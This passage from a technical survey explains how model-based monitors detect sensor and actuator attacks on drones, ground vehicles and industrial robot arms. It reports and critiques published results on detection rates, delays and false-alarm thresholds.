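| IRIS+ drone | Controller gain changed by a factor of six | 1.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | False steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | False GPS position | 0.6 s |

The third case shows the benefit of including the controller in the model. After the gain changed, the sensors still reported the true motion and the motors still followed their commands, so checking against a model of the body alone would not have revealed the attack. Detection took longer because the altered gain took time to affect the flight, as the drone began to circle and gradually lost its balance. In the first two cases, the alarm came within a tenth of a second, but the drone still crashed because the prototype detected attacks but did not respond to them.

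Most of these attacks were blatant. In a separate test of attack size, the researchers replaced the roll reading with random values, which ranged from −36 to +36 degrees at the 10% setting. Numbers spread evenly over that range have a mean square of 432, nearly five times the threshold. When the researchers varied the threshold, the monitor began to miss attacks only when the threshold was very high. The perfect detection rate is therefore little evidence that the monitor would catch errors of 10 or 15 degrees, let alone smaller ones.

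The monitor worked well in wind. In a sharp turn, the error stayed small in winds of up to 25 m/s, which is storm force, but rose clearly at 30 m/s. Above 35 m/s, the drone could not take off.

### Nonlinear equations and a continuous filter

Linear equations are most accurate close to the conditions in which engineers fitted them. A drone leaves those conditions whenever it tilts, because part of its thrust then points sideways. Its vertical acceleration is

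*v̇* = (*U*/*m*) cos *φ* cos *θ* − *g*

where *U* is the total thrust, *m* the mass, *φ* the roll angle, *θ* the pitch angle (forward or backward tilt) and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the thrust exactly balances the drone's weight and the drone then rolls 30 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so the drone starts to fall with an acceleration of 1.3 m/s². A linear model fitted around level flight predicts no vertical acceleration, and it would count the fall as an error.

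*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear model with equations of this kind. Its quadcopter model has twelve equations, which track position, velocity, the three angles and the angles' rates of change. The unknowns are physical quantities: the mass, three moments of inertia, the arm length, and one factor each for thrust and drag. System identification again finds them from recorded flights.

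For cars, they used the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another:

*β* = arctan[*l*ᵣ tan *δ* / (*l*ᵣ + *l*_f)],  *ψ̇* = (*v*/*l*ᵣ) sin *β*

The steering angle is *δ*, the speed is *v*, and *l*_f and *l*ᵣ are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles. *β* is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, and *ψ̇* is the car's rate of turn. A car with both axles 1.3 m from its centre of mass, travelling at 10 m/s with a steering angle of 5 degrees, should turn at about 19 degrees per second. A gyroscope reading of zero would be inconsistent with the steering, unless the car were skidding, which the equations leave out.

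These models take motor or steering commands as input, not the targets, so they describe the vehicle without its controller. A monitor using them would therefore miss the altered controller gain that the 2018 monitor detected.

Quinonez and colleagues also changed how the prediction runs. They used an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear equations, instead of letting the model run on its own for a few seconds and then restarting it. At each step, the filter predicts the next reading from its last estimate and the latest commands, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading. The size of this correction depends on how noisy the sensor and the model are. To calculate it, the filter replaces the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation around the current estimate, which it updates at every step.

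Each reading corrects the estimate, so false readings can pull the estimate towards them. An abrupt jump still produces a large residual, but a slow drift can go undetected for a long time, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out. To catch small errors that persist, Quinonez and colleagues feed the residuals into a CUSUM, a running total with no fixed window. An attacker therefore can't wait for a scheduled reset and start again.

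### The comparison with linear invariants

Quinonez and colleagues implemented their detector on an Intel Aero drone, in a drone simulator and on a small self-driving car that uses a camera to follow a line. On the drone, false GPS data raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. On the car, they replaced the camera's images with false ones that shifted the line by half a metre, which raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The attacks were again software that published false data.

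They then compared their detector with a linear one on attacks that falsified a drone's gyroscope readings. The nonlinear detector caught nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the linear detector had to accept a false-alarm rate of around 40% to catch as many. The linear detector was also slower to detect attacks, partly because its larger prediction errors required a higher threshold and partly because it reset its running total of those errors to zero at the end of each window. The results for the car were similar.

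The gap is large but needs careful interpretation. The linear detector was the researchers' own version of the 2018 method, with a three-second window and an ordinary Kalman filter, whereas Choi and colleagues used no filter and chose a separate window for each vehicle. The experiment also changed the equations and the statistic together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the gap. The paper gives the false-alarm rates without specifying what they are percentages of. If 2% refers to individual decisions, a detector that makes 100 decisions a second would raise two false alarms a second on average.

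Wind was a bigger problem for the nonlinear detector. The real flights took place in calm weather, so Quinonez and colleagues simulated gusts, which caused false alarms. The difference from the 2018 result probably comes from what each model includes. A drone that holds its commanded roll in a gust still satisfies an invariant relating target roll to actual roll. But to hold that roll, the controller sends unusual commands to the motors, and a model of the body alone predicts that the drone will rotate in response. The wind counteracts that rotation, so the residual grows. The 2018 monitor's looser threshold would also have helped. The false alarms stopped when the researchers added a simulated wind sensor and included its measurements in the equations.

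Even with the extra mathematics, the detector used only 5.4% of the processor's time on the drone and about 2.3% on the car. The researchers also tested it against attackers who know how it works and stay below its threshold, which the 2018 experiments had not done.

### Finding the corrupted sensor or motor

An alarm is more useful if it identifies which part not to trust. The 2018 monitor shows only that the vehicle's behaviour doesn't match the model's prediction. Quinonez and colleagues keep a separate total for each sensor, which helps, but all the sensors feed the same filter. A false reading from one sensor can distort the filter's estimate, and so distort the predictions for the working sensors too.

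Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, avoid this by running several estimators side by side, each of which trusts different sensors. Their system, RIDS (robot intrusion detection system), adds two unknowns to the usual equations:

*x*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ₋₁ + *d*ᵃ) + noise,  *z*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ) + *d*ˢ + noise

Here *u* is the motor command, *z* is the set of sensor readings, *d*ᵃ is whatever an attacker adds to the command, and *d*ˢ is whatever an attacker adds to the readings. The function *f* carries the robot's state forward, and *h* gives the readings that a state should produce. Without an attack, *d*ᵃ and *d*ˢ are both zero. Each estimator calculates them in four steps:

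1. It predicts the next state from the planned command and compares the prediction with its trusted sensors. It treats any difference as the effect of an altered command, which gives an estimate of *d*ᵃ.
2. It repeats the prediction with the command corrected by that amount.
3. It adjusts the new prediction to fit the trusted sensors more closely.
4. It compares the result with the remaining sensors. Any difference is an estimate of *d*ˢ.

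Each estimator also calculates how well its assumption fits the evidence, and RIDS accepts the one with the highest likelihood. Suppose a robot with two driven wheels is moving due north, and an attacker shifts its position reading 7 cm to the east. The estimator that relies on the position reading gets a low likelihood, because the reading implies a sudden sideways jump that no wheel command could produce. An estimator that relies on the wheel encoders calculates that the robot is moving as commanded and attributes the 7 cm to the positioning system. If the attacker changes the wheel speeds instead, all the sensors measure the same unexpected turn, and every estimator attributes the error to the command.

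Two corrupted sensors cannot outvote a good one just by agreeing with each other, because their readings must also fit the motion that the commands and the robot's mechanics allow. The method needs at least one uncorrupted sensor, and each set of sensors that an estimator trusts must be able to determine the robot's whole state. A compass gives only heading, for example, so an estimator would have to pair it with a position sensor such as GPS. Three sensors have seven possible combinations in which at least one is clean. Three estimators, each trusting a single sensor, are enough to detect the same attacks, but adding estimators that trust several sensors makes the results more precise.

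Guo and colleagues tested RIDS on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot that carried wheel encoders and a laser range finder and received its position from cameras in the room. The robot drove around three obstacles at about 5 cm per second, and 11 of the 20 runs included an attack. Some attacks used software to change sensor readings or wheel commands. In the physical attacks, the researchers jammed a wheel, covered part of the range finder, cut off its data or overrode the positioning signal.

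RIDS detected all the attacks and identified the affected part in each. Averaged over the scenarios, the false-positive rate was 0.86% and the false-negative rate 0.97%. These rates are calculated over individual moments rather than whole runs, and many of the errors occurred just as an attack began or ended. To avoid false alarms from events such as a bump in the floor, RIDS delays an alarm until it has two positive tests in a row for a sensor or three out of six for a motor. The average delay was 0.40 seconds overall, with 0.35 seconds for changes in the sensors and 0.61 seconds for the three attacks on the wheels. The jammed wheel took longest to detect, at 0.76 seconds.

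The estimates of *d*ᵃ and *d*ˢ were accurate enough to help with diagnosis. RIDS measured a 7 cm shift in position as 6.9 cm. When an attacker changed the two wheel speeds by 6,000 units in opposite directions, the average estimates were within 2% of the true values, although individual estimates varied by nearly 20%.

These were favourable conditions. At 5 cm per second, the robot moves only 2 cm in 0.40 seconds, whereas a drone at 10 m/s would cover 4 m. Guo and colleagues expect shorter delays on faster robots, because those robots' control loops run more often. In three runs, two of the three sensors were corrupted at the same time, but the second attack always started at least seven seconds after the first, and the two sensors never gave the same false position. All the false positions were shifted sideways, while the route ran mainly forwards. A forward shift would probably be harder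 to attribute, because a burst of wheel speed could explain it.

The same group derived the estimator in *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018), with models of two different robots. The group's later conference paper, *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), covers hardware and software failures as well as attacks.

### Better models and more sensors

Researchers have since mostly tried to reduce the prediction error, because a smaller error allows a lower threshold. One source of error is the drone's battery. As it drains, its voltage drops and the same motor command produces less thrust. If rotor speed falls in proportion to voltage, a 10% drop in voltage reduces thrust by 19%, because thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIMU*, criticise the 2020 equations for leaving out such losses. Their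 model includes the battery's voltage and internal resistance, the time a rotor takes to change speed, and the drag on the airframe.

Wang and colleagues also filter the residuals. A gyroscope's noise changes rapidly, while an attack that steers a drone has to push in one direction for some time. They therefore combine CUSUM with a moving average that smooths out the rapid changes, which allows a tighter threshold. They report that this detects more gyroscope attacks, including stealthy ones, than either the 2018 or the 2020 detector. The program met its time limits on a real flight controller. However, it relies on the motors working correctly, because it predicts the drone's motion from the commands they receive.

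Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, measure rotor speeds with a tachometer on each rotor instead of inferring them from commands. Near hovering, a rotor's thrust and turning force depend mainly on the square of its speed and on the drone's velocity. An extended Kalman filter combines these forces with the drone's position and compass heading to estimate how the drone is tilting, without using the accelerometers or gyroscopes. The detector compares this estimate with the readings from those sensors.

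The tachometers matter because sound and electromagnetic interference can disable every inertial sensor on a drone at once, including the spares. Meng and colleagues say that optical and magnetic tachometers are not vulnerable to these attacks. In simulations and on real drones running PX4, their system detected the attacks and kept the drones flying well enough to finish their missions. Its estimates become less accurate as a drone moves faster or turns more sharply, because the simplified force equations hold only near hovering. It also needs a true position and heading, so an attacker who spoofs GPS at the same time would undermine the comparison.

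Machine learning can correct for errors in a physical model. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, notes that model-based checks often struggle on small drones because the models are incomplete and the disturbances are hard to describe. It describes hybrid methods as a response to this problem; these pass the physical model's residuals to a learned classifier. AVMON, a detector by Abdo, Malek and colleagues, instead trains a small estimator to predict the physical model's remaining error, and subtracts that error before testing for an attack. They tested it on a radio-controlled car and on a drone simulator connected to real flight hardware. Such an estimator has to be trained on attack-free journeys, or it may learn to treat the effects of an attack as model error, which the detector would then subtract.

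Tests on real flights remain few, and most are short. For *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026), researchers built a drone around a Pixhawk, a common flight controller, and flew five scenarios, including normal flight, ten times each. In one scenario, they replayed sensor and command data from an earlier mission. Such data can fit the drone's mechanics perfectly, because the drone really did fly that way, but the researchers found detectable inconsistencies with the mission under way. Ten repetitions capture some variation in sensor noise and weather, but not all that a drone would meet in a season of daily use. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) concludes that existing defences against attacks on small drones' inertial and other sensors fail in real flight, where vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic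 interference either hide the signs of spoofing or set off false alarms.

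## Checking industrial arms by torque, path and independent measurements

A monitor for an industrial arm has to distinguish the forces of ordinary contact from the effects of an attack. The arm picks up parts, presses them into place and sometimes bumps into a fixture or a person, and each contact changes the forces on its joints. In other respects, an arm should be easier to predict than a drone, because it is bolted to the floor, out of the wind, and often repeats one movement thousands of times a day.

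### The torques in a moving arm

The equation for a whole arm extends the single-joint equation used for the RAVEN II:

*M*(*q*)*q̈* + *C*(*q*, *q̇*)*q̇* + *g*(*q*) + *f*(*q̇*) = *τ* + *τ*ₑₓₜ

- *q*, *q̇* and *q̈* are again angles, velocities and accelerations, now with one entry per joint.
- *M*(*q*) is the mass matrix, which relates the joints' accelerations to the torques they require. It depends on the pose, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
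- *C*(*q*, *q̇*)*q̇* contains the centrifugal and Coriolis torques, which the moving links exert on one another.
- *g*(*q*) is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity.
- *f*(*q̇*) is the friction in the motors and gears.
- *τ* is the torque from the motors, and *τ*ₑₓₜ is the torque from anything outside that pushes or pulls on the arm.

The simplest residual is the predicted torque minus the measured torque:

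*r* = *M̂q̈* + *Ĉq̇* + *ĝ* + *f̂* − *τ*

The hats mark the model's estimates. If they are correct, *r* equals *τ*ₑₓₜ, which is zero while the arm moves freely. Suppose the arm picks up a 2 kg part that nobody has entered in its settings and holds it still at a horizontal distance of 0.8 m from a joint. The part weighs 2 × 9.81 = 19.6 N. That joint's motor must supply 19.6 × 0.8 = 15.7 N·m more than the model predicts, so *r* is −15.7 N·m.

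The acceleration *q̈* is hard to obtain accurately. Most robots do not measure it, and *CARO* (2026), a paper on walking robots, notes that calculating it from other measurements can make it noisy. Suppose each encoder reading is off by up to 0.00001 radians and the readings come 1 ms apart. Calculating acceleration from three successive readings means dividing by the square of the time step, so the error can reach 40 rad/s². For a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², that is a torque error of 40 N·m, more than twice the effect of the 2 kg part. Smoothing the readings reduces the error but delays detection.

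### The momentum observer

The generalized-momentum observer avoids the problem by tracking momentum, which depends on velocity. De Luca and Mattone presented it in 2003, and *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) adapts their method to flexible arms that bend along their length. The arm's generalized momentum is

*p* = *M*(*q*)*q̇*

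and its rate of change is *ṗ* = *Mq̈* + *Ṁq̇*. The arm equation gives an expression for *Mq̈* that contains no acceleration. Substituting it, and using the identity *Ṁ* = *C* + *C*ᵀ, gives

*ṗ* = *τ* + *τ*ₑₓₜ + *C*ᵀ*q̇* − *g* − *f*

The monitor can calculate every term on the right except *τ*ₑₓₜ from joint angles, velocities and motor torques. It adds up the known terms over time and compares the total with the actual momentum:

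*r*(*t*) = *K* [ *p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (*τ* + *C*ᵀ*q̇* − *g* − *f* + *r*) d*s* ]

Differentiating this equation gives *ṙ* = *K*(*τ*ₑₓₜ − *r*), so the residual converges to the outside torque at a rate set by the observer gain *K*. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) derives the same behaviour for robots in which several legs carry one platform, provided the model's gravity, friction and velocity terms are accurate.

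With a gain of *K* = 50 per second, a sudden torque of 15.7 N·m takes the residual past a threshold of 5 N·m in about 8 ms. A higher gain speeds up detection but also amplifies noise. In a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², a velocity error of 0.01 rad/s shifts the residual by 0.5 N·m at *K* = 50, but by 5 N·m at *K* = 500, enough to reach the threshold. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that a poor choice of gain can lead to false contact alarms, which make the robot work less efficiently.

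The source of *τ* also affects whether the monitor can detect an altered command. If the monitor predicts from the original command, the alteration shows up in the residual, as with the warehouse vehicle. If it uses the torque measured at the motor, the residual stays at zero because the arm moves as that torque implies. Measured torque is better for detecting collisions, but the monitor must also compare it with the original command to detect this kind of attack.

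### One residual, several causes

A residual of −15.7 N·m can have several causes, because errors in the mass, gravity and friction terms affect the residual in the same way as an outside torque. A person produces this value by leaning on the arm with a force of 19.6 N at the point where it held the part. An attacker produces the same value by deleting a 2 kg part from the arm's payload setting while the arm is carrying it. Worn gears can also change the residual by adding friction, and an attacker who falsifies the torque reading can change it by any amount.

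The causes are easier to separate when the arm moves. If the arm lifts the part until the horizontal distance is 0.4 m, the residual shrinks to 7.8 N·m, and it disappears when the gripper releases the part. The part also adds 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 kg·m² of inertia, so the residual changes whenever the joint speeds up or slows down. Friction opposes the motion, so a residual from worn gears changes sign when the joint reverses. That residual also tends to grow over weeks, and a short test movement with an empty gripper each morning would reveal the trend.

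A collision starts abruptly, and knowing which joints it loads helps to locate it. A blow to the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base, but not the wrist. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) uses this pattern to find which link has hit something. Joint torques do not always contain enough information to determine the contact's force and exact position. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint leg moving in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (two components of force and one position along the leg) but the joints supply only two torques.

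An attack has no mechanical signature of its own, because the attacker can imitate a heavy part or a stiff gear. For other evidence, staff can weigh the part, find out who last changed the payload setting, compare the running program with a stored copy, and check camera footage for contact with the arm. If they find no mechanical cause, an attack becomes more likely, but a modelling error is still possible.

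### Comparing each cycle with the expected path

Torque is a poor indicator of whether an arm is doing its job, because a welding arm that runs 5 mm to one side of the seam needs almost the same torques as one that follows it. For repetitive work, a monitor can instead compare the motion with a recorded or programmed path. This comparison is not possible when a learned policy chooses the arm's movements afresh each time, because there is no reference path.

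The monitor first has to match each moment of the new cycle to a moment in the reference cycle. It then has to measure both how far the arm is from the path and how early or late it reaches each point. If a welding arm should move at 200 mm/s and an attacker raises the speed to 220 mm/s, the arm stays on the path but is 20 mm ahead of schedule after one second, and the weld gets less heat. An alignment method that stretches time, such as dynamic time warping, removes this timing difference, so the monitor has to check the amount of stretching as well as the distance that remains after alignment.

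Narayanan's *ROS Anomaly Detector package* (2018) looks for unintended deviations while a Yaskawa Motoman MH5 arm carries out its task. The method, by Narayanan and Bobba, sets a tolerance around the programmed path and trains a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal samples. It has no measure of timing. Avanzi, Longari and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Intrusion Detection for Industrial Robots*, designed attacks to exploit this gap and built a detector that predicts each joint angle from two earlier ones:

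*y*ₜ = *c* + *θy*ₜ₋₁ + *Θy*ₜ₋ₛ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ₋₁ is the angle one sample ago, *y*ₜ₋ₛ is the angle at the same point in the previous cycle, and *ε*ₜ is random error. The detector fits *c*, *θ* and *Θ* to the last five cycles and predicts the whole next cycle. Replaying a single recorded cycle as the reference, though simpler, would drift out of step with the arm because the length of a cycle is rarely an exact multiple of the time between samples. A mismatch of 0.04 seconds per cycle would grow to 4 seconds after 100 cycles. For each joint, the detector compares the prediction error with a threshold taken from attack-free data, then counts the joints whose error exceeds it.

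Avanzi and colleagues tested this on an ABB IRB 140 arm, sampled ten times a second. In the first experiment, the arm repeatedly picked up an object and put it down about half a metre away, and the attack changed where it put the object down. In the second, the attack raised the speed by 0.1 mm/s every five cycles. In the third, the arm had to cover an area three times with each of two patterns, as in painting or sanding, and the attack made it use one pattern twice and the other four times. The table gives the results for the real arm when the detector judged whole cycles.

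| Attack | Attacked cycles detected | Normal cycles with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Position moved by 1 mm | 2 of 4 | 15 of 114 |
| Position moved by 2 mm | 2 of 4 | 0 of 113 |
| Position moved by 5 mm | 4 of 4 | 2 of 114 |
| Speed raised gradually | 60 of 149 | 4 of 94 |
| Wrong number of repeats | 4 of 4 | 1 of 110 |

In simulation, the detector caught all four attacked cycles at each distance, with no false alarms in 115 normal cycles. The real arm varies more from cycle to cycle, which makes the 1 mm attack hard to distinguish from normal variation. Even at 5 mm, the detector raised 2 false alarms in 114 cycles. At about six seconds per cycle, that is one every five or six minutes, which might be too frequent to tolerate. Four attacked cycles are also too few to establish a detection rate.

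The detector keeps refitting itself to recent cycles, so it can learn a gradual attack as normal behaviour. Avanzi and colleagues changed the arm's speed gradually to test this weakness. The detector raised an alarm after 90 cycles, when the arm was 1.8 mm/s, or 0.9%, too fast. They attribute the detection to the cycle length *s*, which they measured once and never updated. As the arm sped up, its cycles became shorter and no longer lined up with the prediction.

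They also ran the older method, the support vector machine, on their simulated data. It nearly matched the new detector on a 5 mm shift, with an F1 score of 0.93 against 0.92, and was better at finding smaller shifts. But on the gradual change of speed it scored 0.01, against 0.27 for the new detector.

Some arms choose between several movements according to a signal, such as a sensor that identifies the next product on a conveyor. Avanzi and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on the joint angles and the signal of such an arm. When an attack caused the real arm to make the wrong movement, the network flagged 91% of the attacked samples and 0.4% of the normal ones, with a delay of 0.75 seconds. But if the attacker forges the signal itself, the arm and the network receive the same false input, so the movement looks correct.

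None of these checks covers the tool at the end of the arm. Avanzi and colleagues note that an attacker could change the temperature of a welding tool and produce weak welds while the arm follows its path perfectly.

### When the position reports are false

Avanzi and colleagues assume an attacker may control the whole robot controller, but their experiments used joint angles logged in that controller's memory. They recommend that factories collect the data with a separate device wired directly to the joint sensors.

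*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 demonstration in which researchers hacked an ABB IRB 140, changed its trajectory, and showed they could manipulate its interface and logs to make it appear to be operating normally. *CORMAND2* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that automates such an attack, tested on seven robots from six manufacturers. The program alters the robot's operation and sends false movement data to the factory's supervisory system. A path check on those data would miss even a large deviation by the arm, because it would be comparing one normal cycle with another.

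A torque check can miss a falsified joint angle even if the torque readings are true. Holding a 10 kg link still, with its centre of mass 0.4 m from the joint, takes 39 N·m when the link is horizontal and less as it rises, in proportion to the cosine of its angle. If the link is at 45 degrees and the attacker reports 55, the predicted torque is wrong by 5.2 N·m. If the link is horizontal and the attacker reports 10 degrees, the error is only 0.6 N·m, which friction could easily hide. For a joint that turns about a vertical axis, the torque due to gravity does not change with the angle, so it cannot be used to check the reported angle. An attacker who also falsifies the torque readings can hide even the larger errors, for example by replaying torques and angles from the same normal cycle.

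Independent measurements avoid this problem because they reach the monitor without passing through the controller.

### A camera as a witness

ViSTR-GP uses a fixed camera above the arm. Aftabi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the camera but may control the robot's controller and network. They tested the system on a six-joint Yaskawa arm in a laboratory at the University of South Carolina, where the arm assembled and took apart a four-piece model rocket. Each cycle lasted about 21 seconds, or 634 video frames at 30 frames per second.

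For each frame, the system receives a picture of 480 by 640 pixels and the six joint angles reported by the encoders. Image software called SAM-Track separates the arm from the background, after a person has clicked on the arm a few times in the first frame. The result is a mask *X*, a grid of numbers that shows which pixels belong to the arm. The system then estimates the joint angles with two sets of fitted weights:

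*â* = *B*ₕ *X B*_w

*B*_w combines the 640 columns of the mask into one, and *B*ₕ turns the resulting 480 numbers into six angles. This takes 3,520 weights, whereas an unrestricted linear formula would need 1.8 million. The small number matters because Aftabi and colleagues had only ten normal cycles to learn from.

The angle estimates had a root-mean-square error of 2.8 degrees, compared with 6.2 degrees for a small convolutional neural network. Even an error of 2.8 degrees is large compared with the attacks the system is meant to detect. On an arm with a reach of 0.7 m, a 2 mm shift of the gripper corresponds to a turn of about 0.16 degrees in one joint. But many of the camera's errors recur at the same point in every cycle, so the system can learn and subtract them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary smoothly over time, predicts the difference between the reported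 and estimated angles for each frame and the uncertainty of that prediction.

The test statistic measures how unusual the actual difference is:

*D* = (*r* − *m̂*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*r* − *m̂*) / *Ω̂*

Here *r* is the set of six differences between reported and estimated angles, and *m̂* is the set that the model predicts for this frame. *Σ* describes how the joints' errors vary together, and *Ω̂* scales the uncertainty for the frame. With a single joint, *D* would be the square of the number of standard deviations between the actual difference and the predicted one. With six joints and no attack, *D* should follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. The system raises an alarm when *D* exceeds 18.5, which should happen in 0.5% of frames when there is no attack.

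Aftabi and colleagues created the attacks by programming the arm to finish with its gripper 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 5 cm too low, then replacing the encoder readings with those from a normal cycle. They ran each attack three times, with one normal cycle followed by three attacked ones. At every distance, ViSTR-GP raised more alarms, and raised them sooner, than the three simpler versions they compared it with. Its advantage was greatest at 0.2 and 0.5 cm, where it raised frequent alarms almost immediately after the attack began. The second-best version used the same angle estimates but assumed the same uncertainty throughout the cycle.

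A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame is too high for a factory, because it means about three false alarms per cycle, or 540 an hour. It also affects how to interpret the detection delays, since chance alone would produce an alarm after about 200 frames on average. The frequency of the alarms is better evidence than the time of the first one. Aftabi and colleagues did not sum the statistic over several frames, though they note that doing so could shorten the delay.

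The subtlest attack was detected sooner than expected, because the change was in the gripper's final position and there should have been little to detect at the start of the cycle. A small timing difference between the replayed readings and the live video could explain this. A joint turning at 60 degrees per second moves 2 degrees between frames, far more than a 2 mm shift would require. A control run with replayed readings but an unaltered path would show how many alarms came from the replay and how many from the displacement. Either would expose this attacker, but one who synchronised the replay more carefully would leave only the displacement to detect.

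The system must also be recalibrated if the camera moves or its lens changes, and its estimates get worse if something keeps blocking part of the arm. The tests covered one robot and one task.

The camera check shows whether the reported angles are true, but not whether the arm is following the correct path. If an attacker changes the program and leaves the encoder readings alone, the camera and encoders agree even though the path is wrong. A path check would detect that attack, and it can rely on the positions the camera provides. If the attacker instead hides the wrong path by replaying encoder readings recorded on the correct one, the camera check would detect the mismatch.

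### Motion sensors and power meters

A motion sensor strapped to the arm is a cheaper source of independent evidence. In *CASPER*, Kayan, Heartfield and colleagues (2023) attached a small board with an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer to a UR3e, a light arm made by Universal Robots. The board sends its measurements over Bluetooth instead of the robot's network. Over about 24 hours of picking up and releasing steel balls, the researchers changed the speed of the joints in eight periods of 36 minutes each. The changes ranged from a 50% decrease to a 100% increase, and the smallest was a 5% decrease.

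A convolutional neural network learned to predict the next measurement from the previous 755, which span one repetition of the task, or about 38 seconds. It flagged 99.8% of the windows with altered speed and 1.4% of the normal ones. Comparing each window with an average normal one, after aligning the two by hand, flagged 93.4% of the altered windows and 1.8% of the normal ones. The network therefore mainly improved detection and avoided manual alignment. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so the thousands of windows represent only eight separate changes of speed. The researchers also seem to have chosen the alarm threshold using the same anomalous data they tested it on, which would make the results optimistic.

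Their follow-up, *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Industrial Robotic Arms using Edge Computing* (2024), moved the neural network onto the £69 board itself. The arm now alternated between screwdriving, painting and pick-and-place. The researchers slapped the arm, hit and shook its platform, gave it an extra 4 kg to carry, and moved a magnet past the board, which changed the magnetometer's readings but not the arm's motion. The system detected these events with about 98% accuracy and took 250 ms for each calculation. Kayan and colleagues consider it a strength that their method responds to an anomaly whatever its cause, but for security staff this means that most alarms may have nothing to do with an attack.

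In the follow-up, the sensor board sat between the elbow and the wrist, so it would not register a change confined to the wrist joints or the gripper. It is also poorly suited to detecting a small, constant displacement, because an arm that makes its usual movement 2 mm too low has almost the same accelerations and rotation rates as before.

Power consumption is another kind of evidence, because moving an arm takes energy. A joint that turns at 1 rad/s while supplying the extra 15.7 N·m for the undeclared part needs 15.7 W of additional mechanical power, plus the motor's losses. Pu, He and colleagues built a module that sits on the robot's power line (*Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection*, 2022). It calculates the power that the reported movements should require, using a physical analysis and a model fitted to data, and compares this with the power the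 robot draws. If an attacker replays an old recording while the arm does something else, the two values differ.

The module, called PIDS, detected an average of 96.5% of replay attacks, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, in tests over more than 2,000 cycles on an ABB IRB120, a KUKA KR6 R700 and a Universal Robots UR5. The system's first publication, *Detecting replay attacks against industrial robots via power fingerprinting* (2020), reported the same detection rate and delay. These tests covered three makes of robot, while the camera and the motion sensor were each tested on a single arm. But a factory would also need to know the module's false-alarm rate.

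A power meter also combines all the joints into one number, so different movements can look alike. An arm turning about a vertical axis draws nearly the same power in either direction, even though one direction may lead to the conveyor and the other to a person. Shifting a path by a few millimetres barely changes the power either. An undeclared part or a stiff gear does change it, so the meter raises some of the same false alarms as the torque residual.

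The three channels also differ in how hard they are to install and maintain. The meter works in the dark and behind obstructions, but someone has to fit it to the robot's power supply. Aftabi and colleagues consider this intrusive, and they consider power measurements sensitive to noise. The motion sensor needs only a clamp and a power source, but it has to move with the arm. The camera needs no contact with the robot and can measure position directly, but it requires a clear view and careful calibration. Aftabi and colleagues suggest combining the camera with a separate measurement, such as motor current, so that an attacker who can falsify one would still have to falsify the other.

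## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on the test that turns residuals into alarms, its threshold, and how often the monitor runs the test.

### Testing one reading at a time

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds the threshold. Engineers can choose that threshold from recordings made without an attack. For example, to get a false-alarm rate of 1%, they sort 10,000 attack-free residuals by size and set the threshold at the 100th largest. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), a paper on drone swarms that use language models, describes a threshold of this kind that comes from runs not used in the evaluation and includes a 5% safety margin.

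Sorting cannot reach very low rates, because a rate of one in a million would take several million recorded residuals. A formula can go further if engineers know how the residuals are distributed. When a Kalman filter has an accurate linear model and the noise follows a normal distribution, its residuals do too, with a mean of zero and a covariance matrix *Σ* that the filter calculates. The chi-square test combines the residuals from all the sensors into one number:

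*z* = *r*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *r*

If the sensors' errors are independent, *z* is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance. Suppose a vehicle's position residual is 0.2 m and its speed residual is 0.1 m/s, and their usual standard deviations are 0.1 m and 0.05 m/s. Each residual is two standard deviations, so *z* = 2² + 2² = 8. Without an attack, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. With two sensors, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm.

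Lesi and colleagues give one in a million as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability. Their motor testbed takes a reading every 50 ms, or 72,000 an hour, so that setting would produce one false alarm about every 14 hours. For three sensors, the threshold on *z* is 7.81 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 30.7 for one in a million. Because *z* grows with the square of the residual, cutting false alarms by a factor of 50,000 only about doubles the residual needed for an alarm. But these figures assume that the residuals are normally distributed. Gusts and collisions produce large residuals far more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the real false-alarm rate can be much higher than the calculated one.

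### Adding up evidence over time

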